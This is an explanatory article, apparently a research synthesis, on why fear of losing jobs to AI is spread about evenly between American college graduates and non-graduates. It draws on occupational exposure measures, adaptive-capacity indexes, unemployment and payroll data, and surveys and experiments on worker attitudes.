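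The results differed by education in a way the averages didn't show. Among non-graduates, 6% of those without ChatGPT and 14% of those with it thought they might lose their job to a more skilled person. Among graduates, the share was 11% without it and 8% with it, a difference that could be chance. Neither group became more afraid of being replaced by the technology itself. Perhaps using ChatGPT made some non-graduates think about how well other people could use it. But Haslberger and colleagues compared several groups on several questions, so one striking result could easily be a fluke.

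The experiment is the best evidence that using AI does not in itself frighten people, but it tested a single session with a much weaker ChatGPT than today's. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* acknowledges that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and spreads through workplaces. A half-hour survey can't reproduce the experience of an office worker who has spent a year watching AI take over one task after another.

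Reading about AI's progress doesn't seem to frighten people much either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Those who read that advanced AI could arrive sooner became only slightly more anxious about losing their job to automation.

### Whether fear makes people use AI more

Fear of losing a job could also affect how much people use AI. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia who spoke to O'Brien and Sanders, regularly uses AI to find health services for patients and expects it to replace social workers soon. He has also asked chatbots for help with planning retirement. Fear might lead someone like Segal to use AI more, to keep up, and lead others to refuse to use it.

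Experiments on this question have mixed results. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, told some full-time workers in the United States and Japan that AI could replace 14% of current jobs and told others 47%. In Japan, but not in the United States, workers who came to expect more job losses became more willing to use AI at work. The researchers asked about jobs in society as a whole, so the American result doesn't rule out an effect of fear for one's own job.

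*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those who watched a video about AI displacing workers were less inclined to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which would move a typical manager down to about the 31st to 34th percentile of enthusiasm. But the managers were deciding partly on behalf of their teams, and may have been protecting other people's jobs.

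Workers rarely seem to avoid AI because they fear for their jobs. O'Brien and Sanders report that 46% of people who had AI tools at work but didn't use them preferred to keep working as they were. About four in ten had ethical objections, worried about privacy or doubted that AI could help, and fear of being replaced was a less common reason. Feeling that AI threatens their identity may put people off, however. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) found less sustained use among workers who felt this way, but it surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the feeling came before the low use.

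People who use AI a lot at work are probably somewhat more afraid of losing their job to it, partly because AI is most useful in the jobs it could most easily change. Seeing what it can do may also add to their fear. There is less reason to think that people who use AI only at home are more afraid. Annenberg counted use of any kind, as the Reuters/Ipsos poll did, and found no clear difference between users and non-users.

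### How much of this would show up by education

Even if users are more afraid, this would barely affect the comparison between graduates and non-graduates. With the 7-point difference that Hartley and colleagues found, the 16-point gap in regular use would make graduates about 1.1 points more afraid. Makridis's estimates of 3 to 12.9 points would make them 0.5 to 2.1 points more afraid. All of these effects are within the poll's margin of error.

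The gap between graduates and non-graduates is larger for AI use at work, at 28 points in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. Even with that gap, if users were 7 points more worried than non-users, graduates would be only 2 points more worried than non-graduates. The margin of error on the comparison between users and non-users was about 8 points.

The unpublished answers from the June poll could provide a far better test of the link between AI use and job fears. About 1,800 respondents were regular users and about 2,700 were not, so the margin of error on the difference in fear between the two groups would be about 3 points, small enough to detect a 10-point difference easily.

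## Do graduates and non-graduates stand to lose and gain the same?

Graduates tend to hold jobs in which AI could do more of the work, but they are less likely to be unemployed and usually have more savings to live on if they lose a job. Most of the workers with jobs highly exposed to AI and few means of coping with job loss are clerks and secretaries, whose jobs usually don't require a degree. Young graduates are worse placed than older ones, because employers have cut back on hiring young people in the jobs AI affects most. There is little evidence so far that graduates' heavier use of AI has raised their pay or made their jobs safer.

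### How researchers measure exposure

Most measures of exposure start from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which counts a task as exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could save that much time on its own, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

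Such a score describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has built a stricter measure, called observed exposure, from records of real use. A task counts only if AI could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude only helps. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by how much of the working day it takes.

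Take a school teacher. AI can grade homework, as Anthropic points out, but it cannot manage a classroom. The hours and scores below are invented to show the method:

| Task | Share of working time | Score in theory | Score from observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching and managing the class | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Grading homework | 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preparing lessons | 15% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Updating student records | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
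| Meeting parents | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The teacher's exposure in theory is

0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.40,

or 40%. Observed exposure is only 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 17.5%, because teachers in this example use AI as a helper and don't use it for student records at all. If schools let software grade homework without a teacher, observed exposure would rise to 27.5%. In neither case does the number give the chance that the teacher will lose the job.

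Real occupations show the same gap between theory and practice. Language models could in theory handle 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33%. Authorizing drug refills is fully exposed in theory, yet Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had zero observed exposure.

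Records from one chatbot are imperfect evidence of how people work across a whole country. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index that also uses Anthropic's records, but only to adjust ratings of what AI could do. Low use of Claude for a task might mean that AI does the task badly, that people have been slow to adopt AI, or that they use a rival product. Anthropic's own measure may be too low for the same reasons. In Anthropic's first survey of its users (2026), respondents said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested.

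### Why many graduate jobs rank high

Industrial robots took over physical tasks such as welding and lifting, and older office software took over work that follows fixed rules. Relatively few graduates did either kind of work. Language models are different because they work with text, and much of what people learn at college can be written down. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, call this codified knowledge and contrast it with the tacit knowledge that people gain through practice. A law graduate learns the rules of evidence from a textbook, but it is harder to write down how an experienced plumber knows from the sound of a pipe where to start looking.

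Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that graduates made up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. Anthropic found that 17.4% of the most exposed quarter of workers had a degree beyond a bachelor's, compared with 4.5% of workers with zero exposure, and that the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average. Anthropic's figures come from the three months before ChatGPT was released, so using it did not cause the higher pay.

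But non-graduates are exposed too. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reports that office and administrative support has the highest average exposure of any major occupational group, at 52.5%. Professional and managerial occupations average 40%, and include many jobs, like teaching and nursing, where much of the work happens in person. Graduates are still more exposed on the whole because so many non-graduates work with their hands, but a receptionist without a degree is typically more exposed than a nurse with one.

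### Who could cope with losing a job

Two people in equally exposed jobs can have very different amounts to lose. Manning and Aguirre tried to measure this with an index of adaptive capacity, which is how well a worker could cope with losing a job. It has four parts:

- savings that people can spend quickly, after subtracting unsecured debts and leaving out homes, cars and businesses
- how similar the job's skills are to those needed in other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing
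- how densely packed with jobs the places are where these workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score because older people find it harder to get hired again

Manning and Aguirre calculated how far each occupation was from the average on each of the four parts of adaptive capacity. They then averaged the four results and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. General secretaries, for example, score 14, which means that only about 14% of American workers are in occupations with lower adaptive capacity.

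The index covers 356 occupations and about 96% of the workforce. More exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million would be in that group, so highly exposed workers are better placed than average to adapt.

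The advantage comes mostly from savings, which have a correlation of 0.59 with exposure, compared with 0.43 for living near many jobs and 0.23 for transferable skills. Highly exposed workers also tend to be a little older, which is a slight disadvantage.

Who are the 6.1 million? Manning and Aguirre list the highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity, and ten of them fall in the bottom quarter. Their employment figures do add up to 6.1 million, and three kinds of clerical work account for more than four fifths of that total:

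| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0 to 100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 | 469,000 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |
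| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| Eligibility interviewers for government programs | 59% | 18 | 156,000 |
| Property appraisers, tax examiners and door-to-door sellers | 50–62% | 3–18 | 118,000 |

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that about 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women. Neither publication gives their education levels, but most of these jobs don't usually require a bachelor's degree. The places with the largest shares of these workers include college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, where universities employ many clerical staff.

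The figure of 6.1 million depends on the cutoff, which is the bottom 25%. Receptionists, insurance claims clerks, tax preparers and translators score 29 or 30, just above it. Raising the cutoff to 30% would add about 1.3 million people, nearly a million of them receptionists.

Marketing managers and web designers are also highly exposed, but their capacity scores are among the highest of all. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisors are also well paid, but their scores are only moderate for highly exposed jobs, because their skills are fairly specialized or many of them are older.

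An occupation's average can be badly wrong for an individual. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience should find work more easily than a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm. The index also relies mostly on evidence from layoffs at particular firms or in particular places. If AI reduced demand for many related jobs at once, a financial analyst's transferable skills would be less useful, because there would be fewer jobs to move into.

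Graduates may also lose a larger share of their pay if they lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Braga, who found that bachelor's degree holders lost 20% of their wages after losing a job, compared with 3% for people who had dropped out of high school. Much of the graduates' pay had reflected training that was useful only at their old firm. But Athey and colleagues found that more educated workers in Sweden lost less. Even if Braga is right, a graduate whose salary falls from $80,000 to $64,000 is still better off than most people who never had a degree, though perhaps not if they took out a mortgage based on the old salary.

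### Unemployment and layoffs up to late 2026

Graduates still have the lowest unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted the following numbers of people aged 25 and over in October 2026 (the rates are calculated from its counts):

| Education | In the labor force | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 7.7 million | 380,000 | 4.9% |
| High school only | 36.5 million | 1,307,000 | 3.6% |
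| Some college or associate's degree | 35.7 million | 1,329,000 | 3.7% |
| **All non-graduates** | **79.9 million** | **3,016,000** | **3.8%** |
| **Graduates** | **68.9 million** | **1,711,000** | **2.5%** |

The overall job market was sluggish but not collapsing. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026).

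Graduates' advantage shrank in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-4. Employment status of the civilian population 25 years and over* shows that their seasonally adjusted unemployment rate rose from 2.3% in January 2025 to 2.9% a year later. In the year to September 2025, it rose by half a point while the rates for other groups barely moved, and graduates made up a record 25% of all unemployed people, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The record is less alarming than it sounds because graduates' share of the unemployed tends to grow with their share of the workforce.

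What happened in 2026 is less clear. Graduates' unemployment fell from 3.1% in July to 2.5% in October, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. These figures are not seasonally adjusted, so some of the fall may just reflect school staff returning to work after the summer.

Unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 6.8% in September 2024 to 9.7% in September 2025, HR Dive reported. For decades, the unemployment rate for young people with only a high school education was about 5 percentage points higher than for young graduates. Among those aged 22 to 27, that gap is now the smallest since the late 1970s, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland analysis described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Unemployment gap between high school, college graduates nears 40-year low*. Young graduates now find jobs at about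 the same rate as high school graduates of their age. But the gap has been narrowing since the 2008 financial crisis, long before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most the latest part of the change. Once they find work, young graduates still earn more and keep their jobs longer than high school graduates.

Employers rarely blamed AI for layoffs in 2025. From January to September, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17,375 job cuts that employers linked to AI and 208,227 that they linked to economic conditions, according to *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. The AI cuts come to about 1,900 a month, while US employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026. AI cuts may well have increased since then, as firms such as Intuit have announced large ones. Employers' explanations are also unreliable, and can overstate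 or understate AI's role. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to poor sales, or it might call a cut "restructuring" when AI made it possible.

Few laid-off workers in Gallup's survey blamed AI, but they may not know the real reason either. Their former jobs are more useful evidence here. James and Pendell found that 37% of laid-off workers had held technical or professional jobs, the same percentage as in the workforce. If AI were already pushing large numbers of graduates out of office jobs, the percentage among laid-off workers should be higher. Technology workers were the exception, making up 13% of the laid-off but 6% of the employed.

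### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI may be costing people work comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many American firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Compared with where it would have been if it had kept pace, young employment in exposed jobs was therefore at

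0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

or 19% lower. The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

Firms were hiring fewer of these young workers but not dismissing them at a higher rate. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do tasks, as we would expect if AI were the cause. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

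Critics have offered other explanations, such as higher interest rates, remote work and the end of a technology hiring boom. Excluding technology firms, or comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, made little difference to the results. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the pattern in data from online professional profiles and job postings, but it accounted for little of the pattern in the payroll data.

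Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. From its peak in mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal can't explain those 17 points, but a longer trend might, because Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

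Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Without any adjustment, employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halved to 9 points, and in a second sample of firms it fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, and the harm may look like AI's effect because graduates have exposed jobs. Or AI may hurt graduates because it can do what they learned at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

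In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed ones. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to graduates. The gap also extended to workers up to age 30, which suggests that experience protects non-graduates less than it protects graduates. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made less difference. That second finding is weak, though, because almost none of these occupations have low exposure.

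The gap between the most and least exposed young workers may be smaller nationally than in ADP's payroll data. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and more of their workers have exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which was within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. However, Tucker found patterns in government records similar to those in the payroll study.

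Several studies have found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale and Brookings found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that AI had not eliminated whole occupations by mid-2025, but young people could be losing out within an occupation even if its size doesn't change much. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers compared with the unexposed, and estimated that it could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point. It also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant and older workers showed no such drop. Young people who can't find a first job may stay at college or take a job elsewhere, and then they don't count as unemployed.

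Graduates who already have a job have so far lost little that anyone can measure, while those looking for their first job may have lost a good deal. Non-graduates trying to get into office jobs exposed to AI seem to face a similar problem, but fewer of them are looking for such jobs.

### Pay and output

Graduates may benefit from using AI more, since experiments show that it can make people faster. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and produced better work, and the weaker writers improved most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents whose firm introduced an AI assistant. Agents using it resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The least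 experienced gained the most, while the most skilled got slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

Findings about less experienced workers aren't enough to conclude that AI will help non-graduates catch up, because less experienced workers aren't necessarily less educated. A graduate in the first week of a job has less experience than a secretary without a degree who has worked in the same office for 25 years. Everybody in Noy and Zhang's study had been to college, so we can't tell from it whether non-graduates would have gained more. People also have to use AI to gain from it, and graduates are more likely to use it.

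Faster work also doesn't necessarily lead to higher pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations with official records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had not measurably changed, and the results rule out average effects larger than about 2%. The data end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker, and Danish wages may adjust more slowly than American ones.

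American payroll data do not show a reward either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay changed similarly in more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed at the same firm, inflation-adjusted base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs, so some graduates may have gained in ways the study did not measure. The study also compared jobs by their exposure to AI, not by workers' use of it, so an accountant who has mastered AI could be doing better than one who hasn't. More encouragingly for experienced workers, employment of people in their forties grew slightly faster in occupations where AI mostly helps with the work.

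Graduates may get any gains from AI first. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, in The Decoder, reports that people who have used Claude longer get better results, based on one million conversations from February 2026. It warns that this could widen inequality. If practice improves results, an office worker who started two years ago would have an advantage over a warehouse worker who starts now. But people who get poor results from a chatbot tend to give up on it, so long-term users would look more successful even if nobody improved with practice.

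### Whether using AI protects a job

Gallup's February 2026 survey seems to show that AI users are less likely to be laid off. James and Pendell found that technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it at least monthly. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) gives the estimated probabilities as 18% and 6%. AI users in other industries were also less likely to have been laid off, but by a smaller margin.

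Only 660 of the people Gallup surveyed had been laid off. If 13% of them came from the technology industry, the comparison is based on about 86 people. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a threefold difference, but the true ratio could be quite a bit lower or higher than three.

A more serious problem is that people who use AI often differ in other ways from those who don't. "Technology workers" include programmers, who use AI all day, and recruiters, who may not. A software firm that stops hiring needs few recruiters, and it would lay them off even if they were expert chatbot users. Workers who are good at their jobs may also be quicker to try new tools, and managers may keep them because they are good. A struggling firm might cut both its software budget and its staff. James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in role, skill or other things they did not measure could explain the result.

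Gallup also counted only people who were still out of work, so the figures partly measure how fast people find another job. If employers laid off AI users and non-users at the same rate, but users found a new job in three months and non-users took nine, non-users would be three times as likely to be laid off and still looking on any given day. Users might get hired faster because they are skilled with AI, or because they have better résumés or more sought-after job titles.

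Across the whole workforce, the link between AI use and fewer layoffs remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff, so graduates' degrees probably don't fully explain it. But Gallup didn't publish separate results for graduates and non-graduates, and the technology industry largely drove the overall result, so we can't tell from it whether learning to use AI would make a bank teller's job safer.

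## Why might fear be even when use is not?

Graduates tend to have jobs that AI could do more of, but they also have more savings to live on if they lose their jobs. These differences may roughly cancel out, which would explain the even spread of fear that Reuters reported. Fears may instead come mainly from the news and the mood of the country, which reach people whether or not they use AI. Graduates and non-graduates may also give the same answer for different reasons, or the poll's question may not have been precise enough to detect a real difference.

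A good explanation also has to fit the past, when fear of automation was more common among people with less education. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 American workers and job seekers aged 24 to 54 in spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. On average, respondents saw a 35.7% chance of losing a job to "automation, robots and artificial intelligence" within ten years. The average was 56% among people who hadn't finished high school and 32% among those with a college degree.

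That 24-point gap exaggerates the difference between graduates and non-graduates, because few workers lack a high school diploma. If about 40% of the sample had degrees, non-graduates must have averaged

(35.7 − 0.40 × 32) / 0.60 = 38%,

or 6 points more than graduates. Gallup found a wider gap in 2021, but it had nearly closed by 2023.

The most educated workers may have started to worry later still. In December 2024, nobody with a doctorate or professional degree in the Boston Fed's survey was worried about losing their job to AI. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and just over 11% of those with professional degrees were worried. These groups must be small in a survey of about 1,300 people, but the change fits the idea that graduates' fear has risen to the same level as everyone else's.

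### Greater risk, softer landing

How worried someone is about losing a job plausibly depends on how likely the loss seems and how much it would hurt. For example, a market analyst might see a 20% chance of losing her job and rate the harm at 5 out of 10, while a shop assistant with no savings might see a 10% chance but rate the harm at 10. Multiplying chance by harm gives 1 for both, so they might well choose the same answer in a poll.

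This can explain the Reuters/Ipsos result only if people have a rough idea of how exposed their jobs are, and if graduates' extra exposure raises their fear by about as much as their savings and transferable skills lower it. If so, fear should vary by occupation and savings within each education group. Graduates should also rate their chance of losing a job higher than non-graduates rate theirs, even if they are no more worried about it.

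People do seem to have a rough idea of their exposure. The average risk that workers gave Hartley and colleagues was 21% in the more exposed half of occupations and 16% in the other half. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) describes a similar link among Claude users, though Claude inferred their occupations and whether they felt threatened from open-ended answers. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the share who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. At that rate, computer programmers, whose observed exposure is 75%, would feel threatened only about 10 points more often than bartenders, whose exposure is zero.

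*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24% of workers in Britain expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain. Their expectations partly matched experts' ratings of their occupations, but also varied with education, gender, age and sector. High exposure doesn't always frighten people. In a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, the people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks, yet they were the most optimistic about their job security. They may be people who gain directly when work gets done faster, such as small business owners.

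Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked about the likelihood of losing work to AI rather than worry about it, in a survey that included 7,106 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. In June and July 2026, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The online Indian sample was unusually well educated, and Indians made up roughly a third of the white-collar group but only a sixth of the manual and service group. Even if Indians were 20 points more likely than everybody else to expect replacement, that would account for only about 3 points of the gap. The white-collar group also includes clerks and sales staff without degrees, so type of job is only a rough stand-in for education.

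Graduates' savings wouldn't have to cancel out much. Suppose that 65% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates work in the more exposed half of occupations. With the averages from Hartley and colleagues, the expected risk would be

0.65 × 21 + 0.35 × 16 = 19.3% for graduates, and

0.40 × 21 + 0.60 × 16 = 18.0% for non-graduates.

Even if savings had no effect on fear, the difference would be little more than 1 point, which most polls would miss. Neither effect has to be large, which answers the objection that two large effects would be unlikely to match so closely. But the explanation is also less necessary when the difference to be explained is so small.

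Fear does vary a lot among occupations with similar education requirements. Among people who use generative AI at work, Hartley and colleagues found an average perceived risk of 26% for software developers but 11% for lawyers, and 34% for cashiers but less than 5% for electricians. Many of these averages come from a few dozen people or fewer, so only the large differences are informative. Perceived risk doesn't follow exposure closely, since home health aides, whose work is mostly physical, were about as worried as developers.

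Clerical workers may be pulling non-graduates' average up. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of working non-graduates were concerned about their own job, but only 22% of blue-collar workers were. If 40% of working non-graduates have blue-collar jobs and are as worried as other blue-collar workers, the rest must average

(30 − 0.40 × 22) / 0.60 = 35%,

which is more than the 30% of graduates. That group includes the office clerks and secretaries who have highly exposed jobs and little to fall back on, so it is where this explanation would lead us to expect the most fear. The poll included only 800 workers, however, and the 40% is a guess.

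The evidence on savings is weaker. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. Fear for one's own job differed much more between rich and poor households in the United States than in Germany, even after the researchers adjusted for education and type of work. In Germany, fear differed by education. But Quinnipiac's poll found almost no difference by household income below $200,000. Richer households also tend to have more exposed jobs, which could cancel out the effect of their savings, much as opposing effects could cancel out for education. To find out, researchers would have to compare people with similar jobs but different savings.

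Money may also do less to ease the loss of a job than this explanation assumes. Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to quit. A fifth would not quit even for 120%, and the share was nearly the same among people with high incomes (22%) and low incomes (21%). Many people value the purpose, companionship or status that a job gives them. A graduate with a year's salary in savings could still dread losing those things, as could a mechanic.

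### Everyone hears the same news

A warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot can still hear that Amazon, Microsoft or Verizon has cited AI as a reason for layoffs. If fear comes mainly from such news, from friends' experiences and from views of the economy, it won't depend much on whether a person uses AI. In that case, graduates and non-graduates should give similar answers about the country, their fears should rise at around the same time, and their own exposure to AI should make little difference.

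Graduates and non-graduates do give similar answers about the country in Quinnipiac's polls, and pessimism about jobs is widespread. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index from Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which combines six questions about AI. Answers from more than 7,300 adults in October 2026 produced an overall score of 41.8 out of 100, where a low score is negative. Positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Many people evidently think that AI will be productive but that workers won't benefit, and they can reach that conclusion without having used it.

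Anthropic (2026) also found widespread worry in a survey of nearly 52,000 people aged 16 and over, which YouGov ran in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. Overall, 64% were worried about it, and the share ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa.

Worry was nearly 10 points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. It was less common among people who used AI at work every day (54%) than among those who never did (70%), so something other than heavier use must be making the most educated people more worried. They may follow the news about AI more closely, or be more aware that it can do work like theirs.

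The Boston Fed's researchers found that fear rose between 2024 and 2025 at nearly every education level and in nearly every industry and age group, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Layoffs in people's own occupations probably weren't the cause. Hartley and colleagues found no clear sign that layoffs had increased more in exposed occupations than in others by late 2025, but the average worker still put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%.

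A single layoff can also frighten many people. Berkowitz cites an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If a graphic designer loses a job and twenty friends hear about it, the fear can spread to friends who work as nurses or electricians.

Politics is another influence that has little to do with exposure. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried in early 2026 about losing their own job or having their hours cut because of AI. Among those who were working, the shares were about 51% and 31%. Quinnipiac's March poll found hardly any party difference, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Arntz and colleagues also found that Americans' fears for their own jobs in 2019 were related to their political views, even among people who did similar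 work, though this wasn't true of Germans.

The main evidence against this explanation is that people don't simply apply their forecast for the country to themselves. In the 2019 survey, more than half of respondents in both countries expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and about a quarter were concerned about becoming unemployed themselves. The correlation between the two was less than 0.1, so expectations for the country explained less than 1% of the variation in personal fear.

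Arntz and colleagues also found that Americans with routine work, heavy computer use or changing skill requirements were more afraid for their own jobs, but job characteristics had little to do with what people expected for the country.

That survey predates ChatGPT, and the two beliefs may be more closely linked now. Still, the Boston Fed found a similar gap in December 2025. Sixty percent of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry, but only 10% were worried about their own job. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 65% and 3%. A truck mechanic, for example, may believe the news about AI but be confident that it can't do repairs such as replacing a gearbox.

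Experiments also suggest that information changes people's view of the country more easily than their fears for themselves. Arntz and colleagues told some respondents about a study of 17 countries in which robots had not reduced total hours worked. Their concern about national unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of concern. The change came mainly from people who were initially pessimistic about technology, but their personal fears moved less than those of less pessimistic people.

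This fits the experiment that UC Merced described, in which reading that advanced AI could arrive soon hardly made people more anxious about their jobs. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports on another experiment in which new information about AI and jobs made American workers, especially those with more education, more negative about future demand for labor. If graduates react more strongly to such information, that might help explain why their fear rose so quickly after ChatGPT came out.

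Golin and Rauh gave workers an estimate of their own risk. Nobody knows the true figure, so they used the average risk that people in each occupation had reported in a 2020 survey. They told some workers that the estimate came from experts at Oxford and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs. About 55% received a number higher than their own estimate.

Workers who got bad news wanted higher income taxes and a more generous basic income, and they became more likely to say they would join a union, so they evidently took the information seriously. But they were no more willing to retrain or change occupation.

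### The same answer for different reasons

A paralegal may worry that a chatbot will draft the contracts she drafts now. A line cook may instead fear a kitchen robot, or competition from laid-off office workers. Both could say they are concerned about AI putting them out of work. If this is why fear is even across education levels, graduates and non-graduates would give different reasons for their fear when asked.

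Fear is common in some jobs that chatbots barely affect. In Golin and Rauh's 2022 survey, workers in food preparation and serving reported the highest perceived risk of any major occupational group, at 47%, with production and transportation close behind. The figure for community and social services was just over 20%. In December 2025, the Boston Fed found the most worry in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), ahead of firm services (15%). Many jobs in leisure and consumer services don't require a degree, and much of the work happens in person.

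Fear of robots can't be the whole reason, because only 3% of workers in trade, manufacturing and transportation were worried, even though robots are most familiar in factories. Leisure and consumer services use ordering screens, self-checkout and automated booking, which replace staff without robots. A cashier who says AI threatens their job may be thinking of one of these systems.

Non-graduates have also heard for years that they would be the first to lose out. In a 2019 survey by Arntz and colleagues, nearly 90% of respondents expected automation to affect social groups unequally. About half of Americans thought uneducated workers would suffer substantially, and almost 20% thought the same of workers with a high school diploma. If non-graduates still have this older fear of machines, and graduates acquired a new fear of chatbots after 2022, similar shares of both groups could now be afraid,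 but of different things. That would fit Gallup's surveys, in which graduates' fear had caught up with non-graduates' by 2023.

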